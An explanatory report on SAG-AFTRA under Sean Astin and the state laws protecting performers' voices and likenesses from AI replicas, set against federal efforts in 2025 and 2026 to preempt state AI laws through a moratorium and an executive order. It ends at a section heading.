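# Sean Astin, SAG-AFTRA and federal preemption of state AI laws

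## Which state laws protect a performer's voice and likeness from AI copying?

SAG-AFTRA is the American union of screen actors, recording artists, broadcasters and other media professionals. It formed in 2012 when the Screen Actors Guild merged with the American Federation of Television and Radio Artists, and it says it has about 160,000 members. The actor Sean Astin has been its president since September 2025. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland is its national executive director and chief negotiator. Members went on strike in July 2023 partly because the studios would not offer the AI terms they wanted, and the union has since pursued the issue in contract negotiations and state legislatures.

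Most of that effort concerns digital replicas, which are highly realistic computer-generated versions of an identifiable person's voice or visual likeness. Film-makers used them before generative AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) gives the example of Peter Cushing, who died in 1994 but appeared again as Grand Moff Tarkin in the 2016 film *Rogue One*. His estate gave permission, and the replica was built on another actor's movements. Anyone can now make something similar with consumer websites and phone apps. A synthetic performer, by contrast, is an AI-generated figure that doesn't match any identifiable person.

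Protection against such copying comes mostly from state law, chiefly the right of publicity, which lets people control certain uses, mainly commercial ones, of their name, voice or likeness. California has had a right of publicity statute since the 1970s. It covers goods and advertising, and has always been in tension with free speech. In 1977 the US Supreme Court sided with Zacchini, a human cannonball whose entire act a television station had broadcast, but gave little guidance on how to weigh such claims against the First Amendment. California's rules for dead people expressly exempted expressive works such as films, programmes and songs, so an estate could stop a company from printing a dead star's face on a mug but not from using the star's likeness in a film.

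Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Congress can replace state rules with a federal one, so that a performer loses a claim under Tennessee law, for example, and gets a federal claim that may be better or worse. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas that SAG-AFTRA backs, would do this. Congress can also forbid states to enforce their rules without enacting a replacement, so that the performer loses the state claim and gets no federal one. The moratorium on enforcing state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 would have had this effect. In both cases, how much performers could gain or lose depends on what state laws now give them.

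### Vague clauses in contracts

California's AB 2602, now *Labor Code section 927*, deals with people who sign away rights to their digital replica without knowing what they have agreed to. It covers anyone who contracts to perform personal or professional services, not just actors. The law applies to a clause that lets the other side use a digital replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person, does not describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and was agreed to without proper representation. Proper representation means either a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms set out clearly in a signed document, or a union whose collective agreement expressly addresses replicas.

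Section 927 makes such a clause unenforceable for new performances fixed on or after 1 January 2025, so it can apply to contracts older than the law. A missing description does not make the clause unenforceable if the uses are consistent with the terms of the contract and the fundamental character of the original recording. The section provides no damages, so a performer can resist the clause but cannot collect money under section 927 alone.

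Illinois's *Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act* (HB 4762) uses nearly the same three conditions. The lack of California's exception helps the performer, but the Act applies only to agreements made after it took effect, on 9 August 2024 according to the state's compiled statutes. It also defines a replica more narrowly, requiring the copy to be realistic enough that a reasonable observer would take it for the real person's performance.

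According to SAG-AFTRA, the union sponsored AB 2602. In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that brings the proposal to a legislator. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2602* notes that the committee's amendments adopted many of the association's requests. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill at the union's Los Angeles headquarters in September 2024. There is less evidence of the union's role in HB 4762, the Illinois law. In a timeline on its website, SAG-AFTRA describes the law as offering the same protections as AB 2602 but does not claim to have sponsored it.

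### Copies that nobody agreed to

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, formally the *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (Tennessee General Assembly, 2024), is the broadest of these laws. It rewrote a 1984 statute that protected name, photograph and likeness but not voice. Every individual, famous or not, now has a property right in all four, and "voice" includes a simulation if the sound is readily identifiable as a particular person's.

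A person can still sue on the traditional ground that someone knowingly used their identity to advertise, sell or raise funds without consent. The Act adds liability for anyone who publishes, performs or transmits a voice or likeness knowing that the person did not authorise it, even without a commercial purpose. It also covers those who make or distribute a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness", if they know that the person has not authorised it. That wording fits a model built to sound like one singer, but it fits much less easily a general service that imitates any recording a customer uploads, and the owner of such a service would surely argue that it is not covered.

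The individual, their heirs or executors, or a record company with an exclusive contract can sue. News, criticism, satire and portrayals of the person as themselves are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment protects them, but a portrayal is not exempt if the work is passed off as an authentic recording. Again, SAG-AFTRA lists the law but does not claim to have sponsored it. The union is connected to the law through the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition it co-founded in 2023. Campaign adviser Moiya McTier applauded the signing in RAMP's *ELVIS Act Signed Into Law*.

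Illinois's HB 4875 amended the state's Right of Publicity Act. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0836*, nobody may knowingly distribute to the public a recording or audiovisual work with actual knowledge that it contains an unauthorised digital replica. The state's older exemption for films, plays and songs does not apply to this ban, but news, satire, documentaries and biographical works have their own exemptions. Anyone who knowingly helps someone else break the rule can also be liable. A hosting service is not liable if it promptly removes the material once it has notice, as with copyright takedowns. In *Gong-Gershowitz Led Measure to Protect Creative Workers* (2024), a release from the Office of Rep. Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz, the Recording Academy, a music industry body, claims to have helped craft the bill and led a lobbying day for it. The release does not mention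 SAG-AFTRA.

California's SB 683, which got attention as an AI law, applies to unauthorized commercial uses of a person's voice or likeness whether or not they involve AI. It lets someone who sues under section 3344 of the Civil Code, the state's right of publicity for living people, ask for an injunction or a temporary restraining order. If the judge grants a restraining order before a full hearing, the other side must take the material down within two business days unless the order sets a different time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 683 (Cortese)* (2025) describes the bill as "not specific to digital replicas" and adds that courts could already issue such orders. The main change is therefore the deadline. The Motion Picture Association and the First Amendment Coalition objected that orders before trial would censor protected speech. The committee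 was not persuaded, because judges must still consider whether the claim is likely to succeed and the section covers only commercial uses.

The enacted text of SB 683 contained a clause that would have expressly brought digital replicas under section 3344, but only if a companion bill, SB 11, also became law (CalMatters, *SB 683*, 2025). Newsom signed SB 683 on 10 October 2025 and vetoed SB 11 three days later (LegiScan, *CA SB11*, 2025). SB 1111 revived the clause (GovBuddy, *SB 1111*, 2026). The governor signed that bill on 30 September 2026, and under California's usual timetable it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because legislators framed the clause as a clarification, a plaintiff can argue that section 3344 covered replicas all along.

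The Assembly committee lists SAG-AFTRA as a supporter of SB 683 and calls the bill author-sponsored, meaning that Senator Dave Cortese sponsored it himself. That is compatible with Astin's thanks to union staff for helping to "draft, promote and lobby", quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action 'Against AI Abuse'*. The company 11:11 Media sponsored SB 1111, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111 (Ashby)* (2026) lists SAG-AFTRA among the supporters.

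### The dead, and performers who never existed

AB 1836, the other bill that Newsom signed at union headquarters, closed the gap for dead performers in California. Anyone who produces, distributes or makes available a digital replica of a deceased personality in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording without the rights holder's consent owes the greater of $10,000 or actual damages. The right lasts for 70 years after death, but heirs cannot recover damages for uses before they registered their claim with the state. The full text, in AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024), exempts news, satire, criticism, documentaries and historical or biographical portrayals. It also keeps an older subdivision that limits liability to uses on goods or in advertising. That limit fits poorly with the new right, and a defendant would probably cite it.

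SAG-AFTRA sponsored this bill as well, and its Los Angeles president, Jodi Long, testified for it. The Motion Picture Association complained that an early draft exempted certain uses only "to the extent" the First Amendment protected them, so film-makers would have had to argue constitutional law before relying on any exemption. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, agreed to drop the phrase.

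New York had regulated replicas of dead performers since 2021, but producers could still put a dead actor in a fictional role if the credits carried a disclaimer. S.8391 removed that option (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York State of Mind*, 2026). Producers may still depict a dead celebrity as themselves in a docudrama without consent, but they need consent to cast the celebrity as someone else. Distributors who learn that a replica is unauthorised must remove it as soon as technically and practically feasible. The protection lasts 40 years. According to MSK, it covers performers who lived in New York when they died and gives a private cause of action.

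Governor Kathy Hochul signed S.8391 and S.8420-A on 11 December 2025, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. S.8420-A requires advertisers to conspicuously disclose a synthetic performer when they have actual knowledge that an advertisement contains one. It is not strictly a replica law, because a synthetic performer by definition resembles no identifiable person. It therefore protects audiences, and perhaps the actors whose jobs the synthetic performer takes, but not anyone's own face or voice. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) exempts audio advertisements, AI translation of a human performer, and promotion for expressive works that use the synthetic performer in the same way. Individuals have no express right to sue, and according to McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*, the attorney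 general or another state authority will probably enforce it. The city's central labour council described both bills as "championed by SAG-AFTRA" in NYC CLC's *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA New York Office*.

| Law | Protects | Who can act | Remedy | In force | SAG-AFTRA's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee ELVIS Act | Anyone, living or dead | The person, heirs, record company | Civil suit | 1 July 2024 | Ally through a coalition |
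| Illinois HB 4762 | Anyone signing a services contract | The signer | Clause unenforceable | 9 August 2024 | No claim of sponsorship |
| Illinois HB 4875 | Anyone, living or dead | The person, heirs, record company | Civil suit | 1 January 2025 | No claim of sponsorship |
| California AB 2602 | Anyone signing a services contract | The signer | Clause unenforceable | 1 January 2025 | Sponsor |
| California AB 1836 | The dead, for 70 years | Holders of the rights | $10,000 or actual damages, if greater | 1 January 2025 | Sponsor |
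| California SB 683 | Living people, against commercial use | The person | Court order, with removal in two business days | 1 January 2026 | Supporter; helped draft and lobby |
| New York S.8391 | Dead performers, for 40 years | Holders of the rights | Civil suit | 11 December 2025 | Championed it |
| New York S.8420-A | Audiences of advertisements | State authorities | $1,000, then $5,000 per violation | 9 June 2026 | Championed it |

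### One voice, copied twice

Suppose a non-union voice actor in Los Angeles signs a game company's standard contract in 2026 without a lawyer. One line lets the company create and use a digital replica of her voice for any purpose. The company later generates all her character's dialogue for the sequel instead of hiring her again.

AB 2602 prevents the company from using the clause as proof of her consent, because the replica does work she would have done in person, the clause describes no particular use, and nobody represented her. The company might argue that a sequel fits the terms of the original contract, but that looks weak if she signed on for a single game. To get money, she still needs section 3344, which awards the greater of $750 or her actual damages, plus any profits from the use not already counted in those damages. She would have to show that the company used her voice on or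 in a product or to sell one. She could cite California decisions that refused to treat realistic video-game avatars of musicians as protected, transformative art. Without AB 2602, the company would have her signed permission, and her section 3344 claim would probably fail on the question of consent.

If a stranger feeds the published game into a cloning tool, AB 2602 does not apply because he has no contract with the performer. If he uses the clone to advertise a diet supplement, section 3344 applies, and SB 683 gives her a way to seek a quick takedown. If he uses it in a free audio drama that sells nothing, the California statutes offer her very little. If she had died and her voice had commercial value at her death, her heirs could have claimed $10,000 for the same drama under AB 1836. California's statutes therefore give dead performers a clearer claim over a fictional performance than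 living ones, who must rely on the common law.

In Tennessee or Illinois, she could sue over the drama itself if she could prove that the stranger knew he had no permission. New York's two new laws would not help her, because she is alive and her voice is recognisable. She could bring only the claims that the state's older privacy law allows.

### What a union contract adds, and whom it binds

Union membership would have changed the first half of that story, provided the company had signed a union contract, because collective agreements bind the employers that sign them. The contract that members ratified in June 2026, with 91.42% in favour on a turnout of 19.25%, is with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, the studios' bargaining body. Replicas already required consent and pay, so the new terms cover synthetic performers. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract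 With Over 91% Approval* reports that the studios agreed to use union actors "overwhelmingly". A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer must bargain with the union and show that it brings "significant additional value" over both a human performer and a consented, paid replica of one. If talks fail, the union can go to arbitration and may seek damages greater than what a human would have earned in the part.

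That is much stricter than New York's duty to disclose, but the parties never defined "significant additional value", so arbitrators may have to define it.

At a labour summit in Washington in March 2026, Crabtree-Ireland called bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). He has a case on speed, since the union won its first replica terms from the studios in November 2023, eight months before the ELVIS Act took effect and more than a year before California's two laws did. New York's original rules on deceased performers, however, are older than any of these.

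How well union bargaining protects a performer depends on who is doing the copying. Neither the game company nor the stranger in the example had signed a union agreement. A strike can't pressure someone who employs no actors, and a dead actor's heirs have no employer to bargain with over a newly made replica. AB 2602 defers to a collective agreement only if the agreement expressly addresses replicas, so union members whose contract doesn't address them have to rely on the statute.

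## What did the moratorium and the executive order threaten, and how did the union respond?

In 2025 Congress considered suspending many of those statutes. On 22 May the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package, with a provision that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models and systems.

It is hard to say how many of the replica laws the moratorium would have frozen. The exceptions were narrow, but California's old right of publicity statute, which doesn't mention AI, had a fair chance of surviving. Laws that legislators wrote with AI in mind were more likely to be frozen. The Dramatists Guild's *Action Alert Oppose AI Moratorium One Big Beautiful Bill Act* warned members that the moratorium would override Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The warning was surely right about the part of the Act that makes toolmakers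 liable, which falls almost entirely on AI companies. It was less clearly right about the part on publishing someone's voice without permission, since that part applies however the copy was made.

### The case for one set of rules

Supporters of the ban argued that fifty sets of state rules would burden AI companies, especially start-ups, and let China catch up. Trump later wrote, in a post that LexisNexis (2025) quotes, "There must be only One Rulebook if we are going to continue to lead".

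A producer who gets specific, informed consent satisfies nearly all of the replica laws at once, even though the laws differ on how long they protect the dead and whether they cover non-commercial copies. The patchwork argument is therefore weaker here than for, say, state rules on how developers must test their models.

### The Senate's versions

Senate rules for budget bills allow only provisions that affect the budget, so the Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. States that wanted a share of $500 million would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. This weakened the argument that the ban would make AI rules uniform, because a large state with many AI laws could refuse the money and keep its laws.

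Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had worried about what the ban would do to the ELVIS Act. At the end of June she and Cruz offered a compromise that shortened the ban to five years and exempted child safety laws and other generally applicable laws, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

Critics replied that the ELVIS Act would fail this test. The privacy group EPIC (2025) argued that a law written to protect people from harms caused by AI necessarily burdens AI more than other things. Tennessee passed the Act in response to voice cloning, and the companies that sell cloning tools bear most of the new liability. To qualify, a law had to avoid both "undue" and "disproportionate" burdens. A defender of the compromise could argue that a burden isn't undue if the company deserves it, but the ELVIS Act would have more trouble avoiding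 a disproportionate one. At the very least, a company sued in Tennessee could have raised this as a defence, and the singer would have had to pay lawyers to fight it.

Jody Calemine (2025), who directs government affairs at the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, thought the compromise "dangerously worse" than the original in one respect, because it would also have stopped people from using long-standing common law against AI abuses wherever that burdened tech companies too much. This matters most for living performers in California, who have little else to use against a non-commercial copy.

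The deal collapsed almost immediately when Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the provision. According to LAist's *Why Trump's new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard*, concern about the Tennessee law and about laws against child sexual abuse material helped defeat the provision. The question was less settled than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision once the deal had failed, and supporters of preemption tried again within months.

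### What SAG-AFTRA did under Fran Drescher

The actor Fran Drescher was still president of SAG-AFTRA during the budget fight, when the union signed two letters to the Senate. The first, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), came from the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition the union had co-founded, a day after the House vote. The signatories warned that the bill would put at risk state laws against deepfakes and state rules that make AI companies disclose their training material. Without the disclosure rules, they said, artists would struggle to prove that anyone had copied their work. They accepted that many areas need a uniform federal standard, but objected that Congress normally enacts "a baseline of federal protection" before it preempts state rules, and this bill had none.

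The AFL-CIO (2025) and more than 30 other labour organisations sent the second letter, which was less accommodating, on 18 June. Performers' likenesses appear in one line of a list that also includes nurses' schedules and the monitoring of warehouse workers in bathrooms. The unions called the states "our last line of defense" and made no case for a uniform federal law. The campaign's letter is probably a better guide to what SAG-AFTRA wanted, since it concerned creative work specifically, while the second letter alone could suggest that the union opposed preemption of any kind.

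Neither Drescher nor the union on its own appears to have commented publicly on the moratorium, but the union was publicly backing the sort of law that the moratorium threatened. On the day of the second letter, Weld (2025) reported in *Union Praises NY Bills On AI In Advertisements, Digital Rights* that SAG-AFTRA had applauded New York's legislature for passing its bills on dead and synthetic performers.

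### The defence bill

Supporters of the ban next tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which attracts proposals that might fail alone because Congress reliably passes it. By then, Astin had succeeded Drescher. In a letter to House members on 20 November, the AFL-CIO (2025) called it "outrageous" to reopen the matter only months after the 99–1 vote. The Directors Guild objected five days later in the *DGA Statement on Proposed Federal Moratorium of State-Level AI Regulations* (2025), which also addressed reports that the White House might act by executive order.

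In early December congressional leaders released a compromise defence bill without the ban. Eleven arts and media unions, including SAG-AFTRA, welcomed this on 8 December in the Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO's *Arts, Entertainment, and Media Unions Applaud Exclusion of AI Moratorium* (2025). They argued that state laws already protect creative professionals and journalists from harmful deepfakes, among other things, and that "the same federal guardrails currently do not exist". By this reasoning, if Congress blocked the state laws before passing its own, members would lose protection with nothing to replace it.

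The first premise is true of performers who can sue under a law like Tennessee's. An actor without such a law would lose only the chance of getting one. The second premise is a little too strong, because the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. A famous performer can also sometimes sue over a false endorsement under federal trademark law. Neither law would help an unknown voice actor much if a clone of their voice narrated someone else's audiobook, so the second premise holds for most of what the union cares about.

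The gap might not be as temporary as a supporter of the moratorium could argue. The 2025 proposals did not require Congress to fill it by any date, and a company with a ten-year exemption from state law has little reason to lobby for a federal law.

The unions objected to Congress preempting state laws before it had passed federal protections. They supported federal legislation that would protect people across state lines and give businesses predictability, though they did not specify how strong it must be before it could replace state laws. They also urged the administration to reconsider "similar attempts" to limit the states. LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* reports that a draft executive order had leaked in November. Trump signed the final version three days after the unions' statement.

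### Why the order repealed nothing

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Only the Constitution, a federal statute, a treaty or a regulation that an agency issues under authority from Congress can preempt state law. *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states* (Bedayn, 2025) quotes Shatorah Roberson, a civil rights lawyer, as saying that a president "can't just preempt state laws" by order. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". Tennessee could still enforce the ELVIS Act after the order was signed.

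Trump could direct agencies to act against state laws. The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job was to challenge those laws in court. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), expected such suits to fail against the most significant state AI laws. It found no federal law likely to preempt them. The interstate commerce argument had also become harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to California's rules on how farmers house pigs. The rules imposed costs on farmers in other states, but the Court held that this wasn't enough to strike them down.

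The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States on the list would lose "non-deployment" funds from a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider making discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. California had a potential $1.8 billion in broadband funding at stake, according to LAist, though it had already committed much of that to specific projects. Gibson Dunn doubted that the threat would change many states' decisions. Agencies must follow the conditions Congress attached to the money, and the Supreme Court limits the use of grants to coerce states.

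Two regulators also had assignments:

- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Its 90 days would start only when Commerce published the list.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs".

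Gibson Dunn pointed out that the FCC had never claimed jurisdiction over AI providers and that an FTC policy statement does not have the force of law.

Finally, Trump asked White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft had to spare laws on child safety, most laws on data centres, and rules for a state's own purchase and use of AI, plus "other topics as shall be determined". Performers' likenesses are not on the list, although the last item left room for them. These exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so the text does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, for example. However, the White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

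### Were the performers' laws within reach?

The order does not define "State AI law", so nobody could rule out a challenge to a replica law. Gibson Dunn read the order as aimed at "AI centric" laws rather than privacy or biometric laws that affect AI incidentally. On that reading, California's general right of publicity is safe, but the newer replica laws are borderline.

But replica laws are a poor match for the order's specific complaints. They don't force a model to falsify a truthful answer. If anything, a recording of someone saying words they never said is the false output. Most of these laws also regulate contracts and publication rather than the design of AI models. The ELVIS Act's liability for toolmakers is more vulnerable to the order's complaints. A company that offers one cloning service nationwide could complain that Tennessee was in effect setting rules for every other state,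 which is close to Trump's objection that some states regulate beyond their borders.

New York's disclosure law for synthetic performers fits the executive order's wording even more closely. Commerce had to identify laws that may compel AI developers or "deployers" to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and an advertiser who uses an AI-generated actor might count as a deployer. But courts generally let states require plain factual disclosures in advertising, so the law would probably survive a First Amendment challenge.

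### What the agencies have done

The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the Commerce list, the broadband conditions and the FTC statement were all more than a month overdue. The Wilson Center's audit, current to 27 August, covers the task force but mentions no published list. The list still seems not to have appeared by early December. If so, the FCC's deadline has not started to run.

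The first court action concerned Colorado, whose ban on "algorithmic discrimination" was the only state law Trump singled out in the order. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join a suit challenging the law by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The department alleged that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to discriminate. The law firm Jenner & Block noted in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department's press release did not mention the task force. In June an Associated Press story carried by ABC News found no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state AI law. That is hard to reconcile with the Colorado case, unless one counts only suits that the government starts itself.

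The FTC eventually published a proposed policy statement and took comments until 31 July. In the statement, the FTC argued that federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's to the extent the two conflict. By then, Colorado had repealed its original rules, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

The case closest to performers' concerns is over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that let users "nudify" pictures of people. xAI sued in July 2026 on free speech grounds. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the Justice Department cited the December 2025 order in a statement of interest, a filing that lets it comment on a case without joining it. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against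 Minnesota's nudify ban* reports that the department objected that Minnesota's law lacks three limits found in federal law on such images, which requires knowledge, exempts matters of public concern and applies only where an adult has not consented.

On 4 September, the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed, and a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law in early October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

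The department's objections would not apply well to the main replica laws. Tennessee's and Illinois's laws already have comparable limits on knowledge, consent and news. California's AB 1836 is somewhat more vulnerable because it has no express knowledge requirement. The greater danger to all of these laws may be the free speech argument itself, which a studio or an AI company can make without the president's help.

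As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Justice Department has challenged a replica law or New York's disclosure law. In November it created another AI task force, separate from the one that challenges state laws. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the new task force as coordinating the department's own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

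### Astin, the union and the order

Neither Astin nor SAG-AFTRA appears to have responded publicly when Trump signed the order. The closest thing to a response is the joint statement of 8 December, issued before he signed it.

IATSE, the union for stage and film crews, said it was "deeply alarmed" by the order. It agreed that the country needs a national framework, but repeated the joint statement's warning that blocking state protections before Congress acts invites lawlessness. SAG-AFTRA had signed the joint statement three days before the order, but did not join IATSE's response.

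LAist reports that more than 100 film workers, from groups including SAG-AFTRA and the Animation Guild, still attended a California legislative hearing that week on protecting creative work. Many spoke in favor of a bill that would make AI companies disclose the copyrighted material they train on.

In March 2026, the White House released the legislative recommendation that Trump had requested in the order, called the National Policy Framework. SAG-AFTRA said that it "strongly supports" the plan, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA 'Strongly Supports' Trump's AI Policy Framework, Says Members 'Deserve Protection'*.

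## What has Sean Astin said about AI replicas and the law?

According to TheWrap, SAG-AFTRA endorsed the White House plan in its own name, so the endorsement is weak evidence of Astin's personal views. He also often shares statements with Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, whose job is quite different.

Members elected Astin president of SAG-AFTRA on 12 September 2025 with nearly 80% of the vote, according to Backstage's *SAG-AFTRA President Sean Astin on Negotiations, AI + Uncertain Times*. His mother, Patty Duke, once led the Screen Actors Guild. His official biography, SAG-AFTRA's *Sean Astin* (2026), lists a master's degree in public administration and policy, five negotiating committees, and a seat on the union's public policy committee. Crabtree-Ireland runs the staff and leads contract negotiations.

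### From a state safety bill to Sora 2

Astin took his boldest position on state AI law before he became SAG-AFTRA's president. In September 2024, while on the union's national board, he wrote personally to Governor Newsom in support of SB 1047. The California bill did not address replicas. It would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against disasters such as severe cyberattacks. The Verge Today's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* quotes Astin as arguing that no other bill sought to regulate the largest language models. Newsom vetoed it, and in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he objected to its focus on the largest models because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Supporters of preemption most want to stop laws like SB 1047, which would have let one state set rules for models that people use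 everywhere.

Soon after his election, Astin had to respond to Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose promoters wanted agents to sign it. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of 'AI Actors' Like Tilly Norwood* reports the union's first statement, which was not Astin's. In a Los Angeles Times interview carried by Magzter, he argued that Norwood's makers had taken performers' work without permission or pay and that the result "manipulates something that already exists".

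That complaint has little to do with likeness. Tilly Norwood is a synthetic performer, so the replica laws don't cover it, and likeness rights wouldn't help actors much against it. If training on films is unlawful, the claim usually belongs to the copyright owner, who is seldom the actor. Astin later told Congress that performers depend on their employers to enforce copyright, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Hearing Confirms Congress is Moving Ahead with Legislation to Protect Creators*.

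On 9 October 2025, Astin and Crabtree-Ireland sent members a joint memo about Norwood and Sora 2, a video generator OpenAI had released nine days earlier. OpenAI was using copyrighted material unless the owner objected. "Opt-out isn't consent — let alone informed consent," they wrote, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2's 'Opt-Out' Copyright Model*. They wanted companies to get permission before using anyone's work, image, likeness or voice.

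The memo conflated two policies. OpenAI already required people to opt in before Sora 2 copied their voice or likeness, according to a joint statement of 20 October in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025). Astin and Crabtree-Ireland credited OpenAI for the "cameo" feature, which lets users agree to be copied. But the safeguards failed, and Sora 2 produced videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened the safeguards. Cranston got a remedy without a new law, though he had a union and two of the largest talent agencies pressing his case.

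In the 13 October statement on SB 683, Astin praised California for "practical, enforceable protections", TheWrap reports. Crabtree-Ireland separately described how the law would get unlawful content removed quickly.

Astin was less specific at the union's convention later that month. SAG-AFTRA (2025) summarises his address as covering, among other things, advocacy to improve federal and state policies. Crabtree-Ireland, rather than Astin, discussed the NO FAKES Act and the union's AI strategy.

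In an interview with TechRadar about four months into his presidency, Astin said that as a labour leader he focused on finding where AI "crosses over" into members' name, image and likeness, and into work the union covers. This concern is much narrower than the disasters SB 1047 addressed. In February 2026 he told the Associated Press that members had known at least two years before the 2023 negotiations that AI was coming and could cost jobs.

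In June the AFL-CIO, which had campaigned against the moratorium, elected Astin a vice president of its executive council. He gave a keynote speech at the AFL-CIO's convention, but SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026) credits the union's delegates, not his speech, with arguing for a resolution on the NO FAKES Act.

### The testimony of June 2026

Astin made his fullest argument on 30 June 2026, before the House Judiciary subcommittee that handles intellectual property and AI. In *Testimony of Sean Astin*, he explained that performers make their living by granting employers the use of their voices and likenesses. He asked members to imagine a performer who wakes up to find a perfect fake of themselves online, where every casting director and producer can see it. Astin said the performer's family may realise that "he would never say that", but the public has no obligation to find out and will "just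 keep scrolling".

Astin said that SAG-AFTRA's members have "almost no ability to protect themselves from this kind of abuse", and that a teenager humiliated by a fabricated image has little ability to do so either. He argued that many Americans may never own property or build much wealth, but their identity should belong to them. He concluded that every American deserves to own their voice and likeness "as property".

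He changed two parts of this when he spoke. According to Rev's transcript, *Actor Sean Astin Testifies in IP Protection Hearing*, he said "no ability" instead of "almost no ability". He also replaced the line about property, saying that nobody should be allowed to "commercially exploit our identity without consent" and that performers should own their likenesses "in the wild", outside their contracts. California already bans most unauthorised commercial use, so the spoken version exaggerated the lack of protection. It also asked for less, at least in the sentence about commercial exploitation.

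Representative Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, asked Astin whether people who don't earn money from their likeness need legal protection too. Astin said they need it as much, if not more, because a 14-year-old also has a reputation.

Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, asked why a federal right was important. Astin described seeing a video of a friend who seemed very upset. He phoned to ask if the friend was okay and learned that the video was fake, but he still couldn't tell when he watched it again. He said platforms need a law so that they know "it's okay to take it down".

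That last point is weak, because platforms are already free to remove a fake, though they often have no legal duty to do so. Chris Mohr, who heads the Software and Information Industry Association, drew a different lesson from the story. He argued that if people can't tell a fake from a real video, some real videos will be taken down too, so he wanted stronger safeguards for restoring them. Astin's story is good evidence that fakes deceive people, but it also makes Mohr's concern more plausible.

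Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, asked if union contracts were enough. Astin said they were necessary but bound only the employers that had signed them. Everywhere else, he said, "nobody other than this body can offer the protections that we require".

Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chairs the subcommittee, asked whether the union would support changes to address objections like Mohr's. Astin replied that a coalition had been working through such concerns for three years, and that SAG-AFTRA stood "four square" behind the NO FAKES Act. He neither accepted nor rejected any particular change. Issa promised that the bill would "move under my watch", according to IPWatchdog's *House IP Subcommittee, Witnesses Urge Action on Site Blocking Mechanism, NO FAKES*. Galindo (2026) reported in *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* that lawmakers were still debating it in late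 November.

### Do performers have almost no protection?

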